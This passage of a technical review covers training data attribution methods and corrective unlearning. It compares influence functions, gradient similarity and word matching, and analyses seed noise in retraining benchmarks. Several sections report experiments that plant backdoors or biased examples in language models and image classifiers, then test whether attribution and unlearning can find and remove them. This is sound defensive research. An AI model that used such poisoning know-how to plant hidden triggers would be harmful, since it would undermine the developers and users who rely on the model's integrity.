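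These results also help explain why ordinary influence functions often rank examples well while understating their effects. If the correction factor, which depends on leverage, is similar for all examples, the ordinary scores are all too small by about the same proportion, which preserves their ranking. In a task that separates cats from dogs, ordinary influence functions put whole groups in the wrong order, evidently because the factors were not similar enough. Stronger regularisation made the ordinary scores accurate again, much as weight decay did in the Iris network. These findings apply to a linear classifier on fixed features, so they cover retraining only the last layer of a model, but not fine-tuning a whole language model.

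*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* samples many parameter settings near the finished model and measures how an example's loss and the behaviour vary together across them. This avoids inverting the Hessian and works for models with billions of parameters. It is most useful for a small number of detailed queries, because methods such as EK-FAC need a lot of computation before they can answer the first one. The method makes attribution feasible in more models, but the paper reports accuracy on a par with the best classical influence functions, which MAGIC outperformed by a wide margin.

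## Randomness in the retraining benchmark

These comparisons treat the retrained model as the correct answer, but that model depends partly on chance. Two runs on the same data produce different models if they use different random seeds, which determine the initial parameters and the order of the training examples. Changing the seed often changes a prediction more than removing one training example does. A low correlation with retraining, such as the one Basu and colleagues found on ImageNet, may therefore reflect randomness in retraining as well as bad attribution scores.

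### How many runs a comparison needs

Averaging over seeds reduces the noise, but slowly. Suppose the loss on a test example has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ between seeds. If a developer trains $R$ models with a certain training example and $R$ without it, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

$$\sigma\sqrt{2/R}$$

Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs. If $\sigma=0.05$ and removing an example raises the average loss by 0.01, reducing the standard error to half that effect takes 200 runs with the example and 200 without it. If the effect is 0.001, it takes 20,000 of each.

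Noise in the reference also pulls the correlation towards zero, even if the scores are perfect. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, calculate by how much, using a result that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904. Let $\lambda$ be the variance that the seed adds to a single run's output, divided by the variance that the changes in the data cause. If $\rho$ is the linear correlation that the scores would reach against noise-free results, then averaging each result over $R$ runs gives

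$$\rho_R=\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}$$

In the example above, if the true effects of single deletions have a standard deviation of 0.005, then $\lambda=100$. A perfect method would reach a correlation of only 0.10 with one run per deletion, 0.71 with 100 runs and 0.95 with 1,000. A correlation near zero from single runs is therefore very weak evidence against the scores.

### Treating influence as a distribution

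In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) treated each training run as a draw from a distribution of possible models, so an example's influence has an average and a spread. To measure both for every pair of a training image and a test image, they kept the datasets very small. One had 150 training and 900 test images of three handwritten digits (135,000 pairs), and the other had 500 training and 500 test photographs from CIFAR-10 (250,000 pairs). They trained ten times on the full data and ten times without each training image, and kept the last five checkpoints of each run, which gave 50 models with each image and 50 without it.

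In some experiments the ten runs started from different initial parameters. In others they started from the same parameters and differed only in the order of the data. Nguyen and colleagues then computed a p-value for each pair, the probability of so large an average effect if the training image really had none. The averages over all pairs were:

| Network | What varied between runs | Digits | CIFAR-10 |
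|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | Initial parameters | 0.331 | 0.692 |
| Small convolutional network | Order of the data | 0.025 | 0.487 or 0.623 |
| Vision transformer | Order of the data | 0.786 | 0.777 |

The paper gives two different values for one of the CIFAR-10 settings, but both are below the value for varying the initial parameters. The initial parameters were therefore the larger source of noise. On the digits, with the initial parameters fixed, almost every training image had a consistent effect on almost every test image.

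Elsewhere, few pairs had an influence that stood out from the noise (p < 0.05). Nguyen and colleagues give no overall percentage, but they found some such pairs in every experiment with convolutional networks and practically none with the vision transformer, a pretrained network fine-tuned with LoRA. They recommend trusting attribution only for such pairs, but finding them requires the repeated retraining that attribution is meant to avoid.

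The p-values are more useful for comparing settings than as literal probabilities. If no image had an effect, a well-calibrated test would give an average of 0.5, but several of the averages are well above that, possibly because the runs with and without an image shared their initial parameters and so were not independent. The test may therefore have missed some real effects.

Noise was probably only part of the problem, because the estimates still disagreed with retraining after averaging. Nguyen and colleagues averaged influence functions and two kinds of gradient similarity over the 50 models, and none of the averages correlated with the average effect of leave-one-out retraining. The correlation was higher among the low-noise pairs, but still weak. The cosine between two gradients, one of the similarity scores, also varied much less between runs than the true effects did. Its average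 p-value on the digits was 0.003 when the initial parameters varied, compared with 0.331 for retraining. A developer who judged scores by their stability would have preferred the cosine, although it was no better than the other scores at predicting the effect of a deletion.

Fifty models from ten runs may still be too few, since the last five checkpoints of a run are much alike. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* averaged over many more runs and concluded more favourably that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy". It trained a network with three hidden layers to predict the strength of concrete from its ingredients and age, then retrained it leaving out one example at a time and used unrolled differentiation to predict the results. With one run per deletion, the correlation between predicted and actual outputs was close to zero, but the correlation between their averages approached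 0.9 as the number of seeds rose into the hundreds. The retrained models used different seeds from the original ones, so the agreement didn't depend on repeating the same run.

This shows that leave-one-out retraining can contain a signal that isn't visible in single runs. It is less informative about influence functions in large networks, because the network was small and the method was unrolled differentiation, which differentiates through training. But the paper proves that unrolled differentiation converges to the influence function, apart from a component in directions where the loss is flat, if training settles into a local minimum and several conditions on the step sizes and curvature hold. The proof doesn't require a convex loss. In the concrete experiment, the two methods' predictions reached a correlation of about 0.9 late in training. The agreement may be weaker in models that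 stop training early.

### When the average is not enough

A training example can also affect how much models vary between runs. In a small regression problem in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, removing one example moved the average prediction most, while removing another moved it only modestly but made the predictions vary much more between seeds. The paper then ranked random subsets of the training data by how much their removal changed the average prediction and, separately, the variance. The top tenths of the two rankings shared only 8% of their subsets for the concrete network and 11% for a network trained on digits, about what chance would give. Of the methods tested, only unrolled differentiation predicted the changes in variance well.

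*F-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya et al., 2025) describes a case that shows why randomness in retraining matters for deletion. Removing one training example always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. Removing another raises it by 1 point, but only in one run out of ten, so the average effects are equal. A developer who will retrain once and mainly wants a reliable improvement should delete the first, while one who will train many models and keep the best should delete the second.

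Panda and colleagues define an example's influence, which they call f-influence, by how easily a hypothesis test can distinguish models trained with the example from models trained without it. The test can make two kinds of error. A false alarm occurs when it concludes that the example was absent although it was present, and a miss occurs when it concludes that the example was present although it was absent. Allowing more false alarms reduces the misses, and the curve that relates the two error rates describes the example's influence.

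Two such curves can cross, in which case neither example is more influential at every error rate. Panda and colleagues get a single ranking by assuming that the two distributions of outputs behave like normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, whose averages are $\mu$ apart. If $\alpha$ is the rate of false alarms, $\beta$ the rate of misses and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution, then

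$$\mu=\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)-\Phi^{-1}(\beta)$$

With $\mu=0$, a test that allows 5% false alarms misses 95% of the cases, which is no better than random guessing. With $\mu=2$, it misses 36%. An argument similar to the central limit theorem justifies using the normal curve, because training consists of many small, similar steps and the combined curve approaches the normal one as their number grows.

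Measuring $\mu$ directly would take hundreds of runs with and without each example, so Panda and colleagues estimate it from a single run of the model, plus an auxiliary model to remove shared trends. After each pass through the data, they compare the gradient on the test example with the gradients on two random batches, one that includes the suspect example and one that doesn't. They treat the two series of similarities as samples from the two distributions. But the network has trained on the suspect example in both cases, and the samples come from different moments of one run instead of different runs. The estimate therefore measures a different quantity from the one defined, which is a specification mismatch.

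The method still worked better than LESS, a trajectory method that averages gradient similarities, in a test on Llama-3.1-8B. Panda and colleagues added 50 instructions with answers biased against Joe Biden to a fine-tuning set, and did the same for abortion in a separate test. For Biden, the top 20% of the method's ranking contained over 60% of the biased examples, compared with 44% for LESS. Deleting that fifth of the data would still leave more than a third of the biased examples. Over the whole dataset, the method's scores varied 64% less between three training runs, relative to their size, than those of LESS. On mislabelled digits, however, it was only 0.05% better than TracIn, so its more stable scores did not help it find noticeably more errors.

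### Why removing subsets is less noisy

The LDS, the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs over random subsets, has a much stronger signal than single deletions because two random halves of a dataset differ in thousands of examples. If the effects of $n$ examples add up, the total effect of a random half has a standard deviation $\sqrt{n}/2$ times that of the single effects. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, this factor is about 112.

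To measure how much noise remains, Vary and colleagues trained models on 300 or 400 random halves of three datasets, with 20 or 40 seeds for each half, and estimated the ratio $\lambda$ for each test example. The table gives the median ratio and, using the formula above, the highest linear correlation that a perfect method could be expected to reach at that level of noise.

| Dataset and network | Noise-to-signal ratio $\lambda$ | Ceiling, 1 run per subset | Ceiling, 5 runs | Ceiling, 20 runs |
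|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| QNLI (question answering), BERT | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.995 |
| WikiText-2 (encyclopedia text), GPT-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

The two language models were less noisy than the image classifier, possibly because they started from a pretrained checkpoint rather than from random parameters. This is encouraging for testing attribution on fine-tuning data.

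These figures also suggest that leave-one-out would be impractical for CIFAR-10. If effects are additive and the noise is the same for the full dataset, the ratio for single deletions is about 12,500 times as large, or 43,000. Even a perfect method would then need roughly 180,000 runs per deleted image to reach a correlation of 0.9.

When models are retrained on subsets of the data, noise from retraining often explains only a small part of a low linear datamodeling score (LDS). On WikiText-2, influence functions computed with EK-FAC and averaged over ten models had an LDS of 0.464, with five retraining runs per subset. Correcting for the noise raises this only to about 0.48. The rest of the shortfall from a perfect score of 1 must come from errors in the attribution scores, or from adding them up as if examples acted independently.

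Vary and colleagues' remedy is to estimate the noise and subtract it. They train at least two models on each subset, measure how much the outputs differ within a subset, and average this variance over all subsets to get $\hat\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. The variance that the data cause is then

$$\hat\sigma_F^2=\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\bar f_R)-\frac{\hat\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{R}$$

where $\bar f_R$ is the output averaged over the $R$ runs for a subset. They use this smaller variance to compute the linear correlation and convert the result to a rank correlation. The conversion assumes that predictions and outputs follow a joint normal distribution, and it was accurate to within 0.006 on average in each of 220 tested settings.

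The correction reduces the number of runs needed. Without it, a developer with a fixed number of runs has to choose between more seeds per subset, which reduce the noise, and more subsets, which make the correlation more precise. Even with the best split, the error bound shrinks only with the cube root of the number of runs, so reducing it tenfold takes a thousand times as many runs. With the correction, it takes a hundred times as many. In the experiments, two runs per subset reproduced the usual five-run LDS with between a half and a fifth as many runs in total.

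A second correction removes a bias that arises with few subsets. On CIFAR-10, it made 32 subsets as informative as 96 without it. Both corrections make it easier to measure how good the scores are, without improving the scores themselves.

The small error bars in an earlier benchmark seem to suggest that none of this is necessary. In *dattri*, a software library for data attribution, Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) repeated their LDS measurements in two ways for a digit classifier and a network that separates cats from dogs. They computed the scores from models with five different seeds and tested them on five different collections of random subsets. The results barely changed, except for methods whose LDS was close to zero.

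The two findings are compatible because an error bar shows how much repeated measurements differ, and noise in the retrained models lowers all of them by a similar amount. The average over hundreds of test images can therefore be very stable and still too low. Neither check measured this effect, because neither involved training several models on the same subset. The noise affects comparisons between methods less, since it reduces every method's expected correlation on a given test example by the same factor.

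The same benchmark shows the advantage of subsets over single deletions. Deng and colleagues retrained a digit classifier 5,000 times, each time without one image, and no method predicted the results. When they retrained on random halves of the same data, several methods predicted the results better than chance, and TRAK averaged over 50 models did best. For logistic regression, where the random seed matters much less, both tests gave positive results for every method.

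### One model and the average run

Averaging over seeds gives a better estimate of what a training example does in a typical run, but a developer has one particular model to repair. Ilyas and Engstrom separate the two questions. If $\hat f$ is the predicted output after a change in the data and $f$ the output of one retrained model, the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f-f)^2\big]=\big(\hat f-\mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}(f)$$

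A better attribution method can reduce the first term, but no method that predicts only from the data can reduce the second, which comes from the seed. Fixing the initial parameters and the order of the data makes the second term zero, and MAGIC's predictions were almost perfect under this condition. To benefit, the developer must be able to repeat the original run exactly, apart from the deletion. The remaining examples have to stay in the same batches, so Ilyas and Engstrom give deleted examples a weight of zero instead of moving later examples into their places.

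A developer who retrains with a new seed gets a random draw from the new distribution. Suppose a model shows an unwanted habit in 60% of its answers, and deleting the flagged examples would lower the average over seeds to 45%. If the standard deviation between seeds is 10 percentage points, about one retrained model in fifteen will show the habit at least as often as before, even though the deletion was right. A useless deletion can also appear to work, because developers are more likely to investigate a model that turned out unusually bad, and retraining such a model on exactly the same data will usually improve it. To tell a successful correction from a lucky seed, the developer has to retrain several times with the flagged examples removed and several times with the same number of random examples removed.

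Unlearning edits the existing model, so it depends on how each example affected that model, which can differ a good deal from the example's average effect across retraining runs. When Panda and colleagues swapped the order of two images of the digit 1, the first image got a high influence score if it was used early in training and a much lower one if it was used later. Averaging over many orders would hide this difference. Scores from a single model may preserve it, but they are also noisier, and a developer who has only the finished model often cannot distinguish the effect of order from noise.

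## Comparisons between attribution methods

Comparing attribution scores with one another avoids the many training runs needed to check them against retraining. In an unusually broad comparison of this kind, Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned seven open language models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on each of five datasets. The datasets were a mix of instructions, mathematics, code, reading comprehension and a benchmark for tracing facts. For each of the 35 resulting models, they scored 1,000 random documents with 12 methods. Four methods used gradients, three used the model's internal states, two used external text embeddings, and three used the words that documents share.

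### Agreement within and across families

Methods in the same family, meaning those that used the same kind of information, mostly agreed better than methods from different families, and this pattern changed little from one model to another. For every query, Schoenegger and Roth drew 2,000 random pairs of documents and checked how often one method's scores predicted which document another method ranked higher, where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only within families. Across families, it exceeded 65% only between shared-word and embedding methods. Agreement could be poor even within a family. On the mix of instructions, accuracy was only 56% between a Hessian-based score and gradients rescaled as in the Adam optimiser.

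The full rankings agreed less. Rank correlation was negligible between gradient and embedding scores and, more surprisingly, between Hessian-based scores and plain gradient similarity, although each of the last two predicted the other's pairwise choices well. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that methods can agree on the relative importance of documents while ranking the whole training set differently. They suggest this may be why very different methods often do equally well in applications.

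For a single query, though, pairwise agreement determines the rank correlation. If two rankings put a share $c$ of all pairs in the same order, then Kendall's $\tau$, a common rank correlation, is

$$\tau = 2c-1$$

so 80% agreement gives 0.6. The pairwise test fits a separate coefficient for each query, and the coefficient can be negative, which means that an upside-down ranking counts as a perfect predictor. Suppose two methods have a $\tau$ of 0.6 on half the queries and −0.6 on the other half. Their average correlation is zero, but the test gives an accuracy of 80%. High accuracy with an average correlation near zero therefore points to rankings that match for some queries and run in reverse for others. A developer who substituted one method for the other would sometimes delete the documents that most suppress the unwanted behaviour.

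Pairwise agreement also does little to explain equal performance across families, where accuracy was mostly below 65%. An older paper, *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP* (Pezeshkpour et al., 2021), suggests a simpler reason. It compared gradient and similarity scores on BERT classifiers. Gradient scores ranked training examples similarly with and without the Hessian, but they correlated only modestly with similarity scores. On a sentiment task, deleting each method's top 500 examples and retraining lowered the probability of the model's original answer by 0.53 for influence functions and 0.54 for the best similarity score, compared with 0.02 for random deletion. Many examples probably supported each prediction, so two different lists could both remove enough of them. Equal success after deletion is therefore weak evidence that two methods identified the same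 examples as responsible for a prediction.

### What disagreement proves

If two methods aim at the same quantity and give different answers, at least one is wrong, and the size of the disagreement limits how good they can be. Suppose each has a rank correlation of $a$ with the true influences, and the two have a correlation of $r$ with each other. Three rankings cannot correlate in arbitrary ways, and here they must satisfy

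$$a \le \sqrt{\frac{1+r}{2}}$$

If two attribution methods produce uncorrelated scores, their correlations with the true scores cannot both exceed 0.71. A similar limit applies to lists of the training examples responsible for an error. If the true list has 100 examples, and two methods each list 100 but share only 11, their lists can contain at most 111 correct entries in total, counting shared entries twice. If one list is right about 80 examples, the other is right about 31 at most. Neither limit shows which method is better.

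Agreement between two attribution methods does not show that either is accurate. If their scores correlate at $r=0.95$, both could have a correlation of 0.98 with the truth, or of zero. Methods that start from the same gradients can share the same errors, as LiSSA and the plain gradient product did in the search for harmful examples in Llama 2's fine-tuning data.

These limits apply only to methods that have the same target. Attribution methods often have different targets, as Li and colleagues argue in their work on specifications. Two scores can disagree and both be correct if they concern different behaviours, interventions or training processes.

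### Exact rankings that differ

To demonstrate this, Li and colleagues used a model simple enough for them to compute influence almost exactly. They trained a logistic regression on 20,000 images of clothing, with a penalty that gives the loss a single lowest point. They then ranked 1,000 training images for each of 1,000 queries, changing one part of the specification at a time.

The comparison used four measures of the model's behaviour. The logit is the raw score the model gives the correct class before it converts scores into probabilities, and the hard margin is that score minus the highest score among the other classes. The other two measures were the loss and a soft margin that always rises when the loss falls.

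| Part changed | Rankings compared | Kendall's $\tau$ | Overlap in the top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Loss and soft margin | 1.000 | 100% |
| Behaviour | Loss and hard margin | 0.747 | 93% |
| Behaviour | Loss and logit | 0.408 | 79% |
| Intervention | Removal and a tiny increase in weight ($10^{-5}$) | 0.980 | 94% |
| Intervention | Removal and a larger increase ($10^{-1}$) | 0.771 | 59% |
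| Training process | One step and five steps | 0.957 | 91% |
| Training process | One step and re-optimisation | 0.043 | 38% |

The loss and the logit put only about 70% of pairs in the same order. An image can raise the score of the correct class but raise another class's score even more, which improves the logit and worsens the loss. The orderings from a single training step and from full re-optimisation were almost independent of each other. That comparison used the inverse Hessian with a little damping, so it is slightly less exact than the others.

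The overlap column matters more for deletion, and overlap does not always rise with $\tau$. The rankings for the loss and the logit differed considerably overall but shared most of their top images. The rankings for removal and the larger increase in weight had a much higher $\tau$ but shared only 59% of their top images. A correlation over all examples is therefore a poor guide to whether two specifications would lead a developer to delete the same data.

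Li and colleagues repeated the comparisons with a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Changing the behaviour or the training process had similar effects, but removal and upweighting now gave unrelated rankings. The two influences also had the same sign for only 5% to 11% of the images, far less often than chance. Incomplete training may explain this. If further training moved every model in the same direction, whether the image was removed or upweighted, the two interventions would appear to have opposite influences. The result would then be weak evidence about the interventions themselves.

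Approximation error appears when the specification stays fixed. For a training step of size $\eta$, the true change in the behaviour is roughly

$$a\,\eta+b\,\eta^2$$

and a gradient score keeps only $a\eta$. Suppose image A has $a=1$ and $b=-0.5$, and image B has $a=0.9$ and $b=-0.1$. The score always ranks A first, but B has the larger effect once the step exceeds 0.25. Li and colleagues saw this pattern when they compared gradient scores with the exact result of the same step. Agreement fell as the step grew if the behaviour was the loss or the hard margin. It stayed high for the logit, which in this model is a linear function of the parameters, so that $b=0$. Influence functions likewise agreed less with exact re-optimisation as the change in an example's weight grew.

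### Choosing the behaviour in practice

The behaviour being attributed can matter as much as the attribution method. Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, a fifth of which had wrong labels. They ranked these training images by how much each harmed predictions on 5,000 other images with trusted labels. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is 1 if all the mislabelled images come first and about 0.2 for a random order.

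| Method | Loss | Logit | Hard margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 0.401 | 0.345 | 0.402 |
| TracIn | 0.349 | 0.602 | 0.468 |
| LiSSA | 0.535 | 0.421 | 0.587 |

TracIn was the least accurate of the three methods with the loss and the most accurate with the logit. Many benchmarks use only the loss, which here would have ruled out the most accurate combination. Similarity of internal states scored 0.216, hardly better than chance, because it ignores the labels.

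Li and colleagues then deleted the top 10% of images and retrained. With the logit, 83% of the images that TracIn flagged were mislabelled, which corresponds to a discovery rate of about 42%. With the loss, the discovery rate was about 27%. Test accuracy rose by 3.2 percentage points with the logit and 1.1 with the loss, and fell by 1.7 after random deletion.

The smaller differences are less trustworthy. Deleting 1% of the images lowered accuracy for every method, even though up to 99.5% of the deleted images were mislabelled. Li and colleagues blame an unstable selection at the top of the ranking, but such high precision makes that unlikely. Random deletion also lowered accuracy by 2.6 points when 1% of the images were removed and by only 0.8 points when 5% were, so something other than the choice of images must have affected the retrained models.

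In language models, the best behaviour to attribute depends on the kind of error in the training data. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 science questions, of which 500 had a wrong answer and another 500 had an explanation copied from a different question. Scores based on the logit of the answer, or its margin over other answers, found the wrong answers with an AUPRC of 0.64 to 0.94, while scores based on the loss on the explanation stayed near chance at 0.11 to 0.13. The loss on the explanation worked better for finding the copied explanations, where gradient similarity reached 0.60 with that loss and 0.24 with the answer margin.

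Similarity-based attribution also improved when it took account of the fault. Similarity of internal states alone found the wrong answers no better than chance (AUPRC 0.10). The AUPRC rose to 0.98 when Li and colleagues multiplied in the model's error on the training example and a measure of how the faulty behaviour depends on the model's outputs.

Another experiment used a backdoor, a phrase that made the model give a wrong answer only in a certain context. Of the 5,000 training examples, 500 taught this behaviour and another 500 contained the phrase harmlessly. TracIn scored 0.87 with the answer logit, 0.48 with the loss on the whole response and 0.10 with the loss on the explanation. No gradient-based score exceeded 0.31 when the query lacked the phrase or the target was the correct answer.

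Deleting the 500 examples that TracIn ranked highest by answer logit cut the backdoor's success rate from 81% to 5%. Deleting the 500 examples that actually caused the backdoor had the same effect, though TracIn's list contained only 84% of them. A list based on the answer margin contained 75% and worked equally well, but lists based on gradient similarity that contained about a fifth left the backdoor almost intact. The success rate was therefore far from proportional to the number of causal examples left in the training data, and a moderately wrong list was enough to remove the backdoor.

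The winning combination did not perform best on every model. On Llama-3.1-8B, TracIn with the answer logit reached 0.46, while similarity of internal states reached 0.63. Li and colleagues recommend testing several behaviours for each method and task, then checking the selected examples by intervening on them.

### Influence and shared words

Word matching is practical for very large training sets because it needs no access to the model. *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues, 2026) compares it with EK-FAC influence functions. For word matching, the paper uses BM25, a standard search formula that scores a document by the words it shares with a query and gives rarer words more weight. The paper ranks 100,000 documents for 100 prompts in six models with up to 1.7 billion parameters.

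In OLMo2-1B, the top 100 documents ranked by BM25 and the top 100 ranked by influence had 11% in common on average. That is well above the 0.1% expected from unrelated rankings, but a developer who deleted the top 100 documents would still delete mostly different ones depending on the method. Of BM25's top 100, 34% were among the 1,000 most influential documents, while 28% of the 100 most influential were in BM25's top 1,000.

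Anders and colleagues propose drawing up a shortlist with BM25 and refining it with influence functions. According to their figures, a BM25 shortlist of 1,000 documents would leave out 72% of the most influential ones, and even a shortlist of 20,000, a fifth of the collection, would leave out about 35%. Influence functions were good at distinguishing documents that BM25 had found from random ones, but refining the shortlist cannot recover documents that BM25 missed.

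The overlap grew from 1% with plain gradients to 11% with EK-FAC. More accurate influence estimates might come closer to word matching, but Anders and colleagues did not retrain any model, so neither ranking has independent support. They also ranked documents by the absolute size of their influence, so the top documents may include some that made the response less likely. Deleting those would strengthen the behaviour.

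### Whether any method leads

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared attribution methods on three applications: choosing training data, finding toxic examples and tracing facts. No method did best on all three. The table gives results for 8-billion-parameter Llama models. The first column is accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, after fine-tuning on the selected data. The toxicity columns show the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), and the last column the share of supporting documents found in the top 50.

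| Method | Choosing data | Toxicity, ordinary data | Toxicity, with safe refusals | Tracing facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of internal states | 61.2 | 0.989 | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Gradient cosine | 58.4 | 0.567 | 0.442 | 0.626 |
| LESS | 60.0 | 0.627 | 0.372 | 0.491 |
| BM25 | 59.5 | – | – | 0.313 |
| WildGuard | – | 0.827 | 0.817 | – |
| Random choice | 60.2 | – | – | – |

Gradient cosine took about 11 times as much compute as random selection and still chose worse fine-tuning data. For pretraining, every method beat random selection, but by at most about one percentage point.

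The toxicity results are more relevant to corrections. When fewer than 100 unsafe examples were mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones, ranking examples by similarity of internal states identified the unsafe ones almost perfectly. Jiao and colleagues then added examples in which an assistant safely refuses a toxic request. These resemble the unsafe examples in topic and style, and the attribution methods flagged many of them. WildGuard, a classifier trained to recognise harmful content, was almost unaffected. A developer who deleted the examples that the attribution methods ranked highest would have removed some of the data that taught the model to refuse.

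BM25 did poorly at tracing facts on Jiao and colleagues' benchmark, although it had beaten gradient methods on earlier ones. In the earlier benchmarks, the supporting documents shared many words with the query. Jiao and colleagues removed this clue by replacing names in the documents, for example Microsoft with Google. Their benchmark also differs from the earlier ones in other ways, so it is unclear which difference changed the result.

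Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, built a benchmark for varying one property at a time. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, such as a function that always returns a certain value, so the model could learn each fact only from the documents that state it. They measured the share of a fact's $N$ supporting documents that ranked in the top $N$.

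When $N$ rose from 1 to 50, this share fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 for TRAK, and from 0.70 to 0.45 for EK-FAC. Adding irrelevant documents in the same format as the queries reduced TRAK's share to zero and also lowered EK-FAC's. The number of different facts mattered less. BM25 did well throughout because each function had a unique name, which again shows how much its success depends on the wording of the data.

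Redundant documents have little leave-one-out influence, so part of the decline may reflect accurate scores. The irrelevant documents may also have had some real influence, by teaching the model the answer format. The benchmark tests whether a method finds all the sources of a fact, which is closer to what a developer needs to know to delete the fact.

### Choices within one method

Yu and colleagues improved the results without inventing a new method, by changing the loss from which they took the gradients. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token (a word or part of one), the usual loss is $-\log p$. They replaced it with the negative log-odds, $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The two gradients are related by

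$$\nabla L_{\text{usual}}=(1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{log-odds}}$$

The usual cross-entropy loss scales the gradient of each token's log-odds by $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to that token. A token predicted with 99% confidence keeps a hundredth of its log-odds gradient, and a token at 50% keeps half. Once a model has learned a fact well, the words that state it therefore contribute little to the document's score. Changing the loss on a query with a one-token answer doesn't affect the ranking, because $1-p$ is the same for every training document. Changing the loss on the training documents can reorder them completely, because $1-p$ varies from token to token within each document.

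Yu and colleagues also counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document, so that irrelevant words could not dilute the relevant ones. In one setting with 50 documents per fact and added distractors, the plain gradient product found 1% of the supporting documents. Counting only the top tokens raised this to 30%, changing the loss instead raised it to 35%, and doing both raised it to 100%.

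The new loss also helped on an existing fact-tracing benchmark, where Yu and colleagues deleted the top documents and retrained. At the largest deletion, the drop in factual accuracy grew from 8% to 40% for TRAK. For EK-FAC, the new loss and the token restriction together increased the drop from 30% to 46%. Restricting the tokens made little difference on this benchmark, and the best number of tokens is hard to choose when nobody knows the true sources.

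The choice of layers can change a ranking just as much. Developers often compute influence from only some of a network's layers to save compute, and earlier work had recommended the embedding layer, which turns words into vectors. Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, tested that recommendation on eight language tasks with planted label errors. They scored the training examples separately for each group of layers, removed the 30% with the worst scores and retrained, using ten random seeds.

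Neighbouring layers gave similar scores, but early, middle and late layers agreed only weakly. On Mistral 7B, the best layers led to 10% to 15% higher accuracy than the worst, usually the final classification layer. Early and middle attention layers did well in the larger models, but later ones did best in the smaller RoBERTa-Large.

Even this ranking of layers depended on how Vitel and Chhabra combined the scores. Averaging lets a few very large scores dominate, so they also tried a vote in which each validation example gives the most votes to the training example it ranks worst, one fewer to the next, and so on. With voting, TracIn on Mistral's classification layer rose from twelfth place to a tie for first.

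On Llama-3.2 1B, no combination of method and layers beat random removal when Vitel and Chhabra averaged the scores, even though some combinations removed a large share of the mislabelled examples. These examples were concentrated at both ends of the ranking, so many of them ranked among the most helpful in the dataset.

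## Unlearning experiments with incomplete or mistaken forget sets

Researchers who corrupt a training set themselves know exactly which examples are corrupted, so they can introduce a chosen amount of error into the forget set and measure how much worse the correction becomes. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) started this line of work with *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, in which they asked how well a developer can repair an image classifier after finding only some of the corrupted examples.

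The researchers tested two kinds of corruption on CIFAR-10. To plant a backdoor, they turned a small patch white in the corner of 500 photographs, 1% of the training set, and gave them all the same label. The network then assigned that label to other images with the patch. To confuse two classes, they swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs, 5,000 photographs in total. They put random samples of 10% to 100% of the corrupted images into the forget set and tried several unlearning methods. They then measured the model's accuracy on new images with the patch, or on new images of cats and dogs.

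### Retraining with some culprits left in the data

Retraining from scratch without the forget set worked better when the set contained more of the swapped labels. For the backdoor, retraining made no difference at discovery rates below 80%, and even 80% was not enough. At that rate only 100 patched images remain among almost 50,000, but the network can still learn the backdoor from them, much as in the hypothetical case where the behaviour levels off after the first hundred or so culprits. The backdoor in Qwen3-8B almost disappeared with a quarter of its culprits still in the data, so the discovery rate that a correction needs varies considerably, even between backdoors.

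Retraining became the standard for judging unlearning because most early work concerned privacy. When people ask a company to delete their data, the request defines the forget set, and a model retrained without that data fully satisfies the request. A developer repairing a fault must instead identify the training examples that caused it. If the forget set misses some of those examples, they remain in the retain set, and an unlearning method that imitates retraining perfectly will reproduce their effect.

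Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give the two aims separate names. Let $S$ be the forget set, $S^{\text{full}}$ the set of all training examples that express the unwanted behaviour, and $\mathcal{A}$ the training algorithm. Untraining aims for the model $\mathcal{A}(\mathcal{D}\setminus S)$, while unlearning in their sense aims for

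$$\mathcal{A}(\mathcal{D}\setminus S^{\text{full}})$$

The two are the same only if the forget set is complete. Otherwise the developer has to generalise from the known bad examples to the unknown ones, and $S$ alone does not determine how far to generalise. Ten cats labelled as dogs might represent all mislabelled cats, all mislabelled animals, or everything one careless annotator labelled.

Goel and colleagues doubt that the known corrupted examples can always be used to find the rest, because results in learning theory suggest that this may be impossible when few are known and the corruption is subtle. In their backdoor experiment, even the complete set of corrupted images had only 500 images, each described by 3,072 numbers.

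### Selective Synaptic Dampening

Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) did remove the backdoor when only 10% of the patched images had been discovered. It estimates how important each parameter is for the forget set and for the retain set, then shrinks the parameters that are unusually important for the forget set relative to the retain set. It does no further training, so the model cannot relearn the backdoor from the 450 undiscovered images. It also took less than two minutes, compared with 50 for retraining.

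Because SSD skips the training, nothing repairs the damage that the shrinking does to other abilities. On CIFAR-10, SSD lowered accuracy on unaffected images by 8.9 percentage points on average, whereas retraining raised it slightly. On the swapped labels, SSD brought no improvement at any discovery rate.

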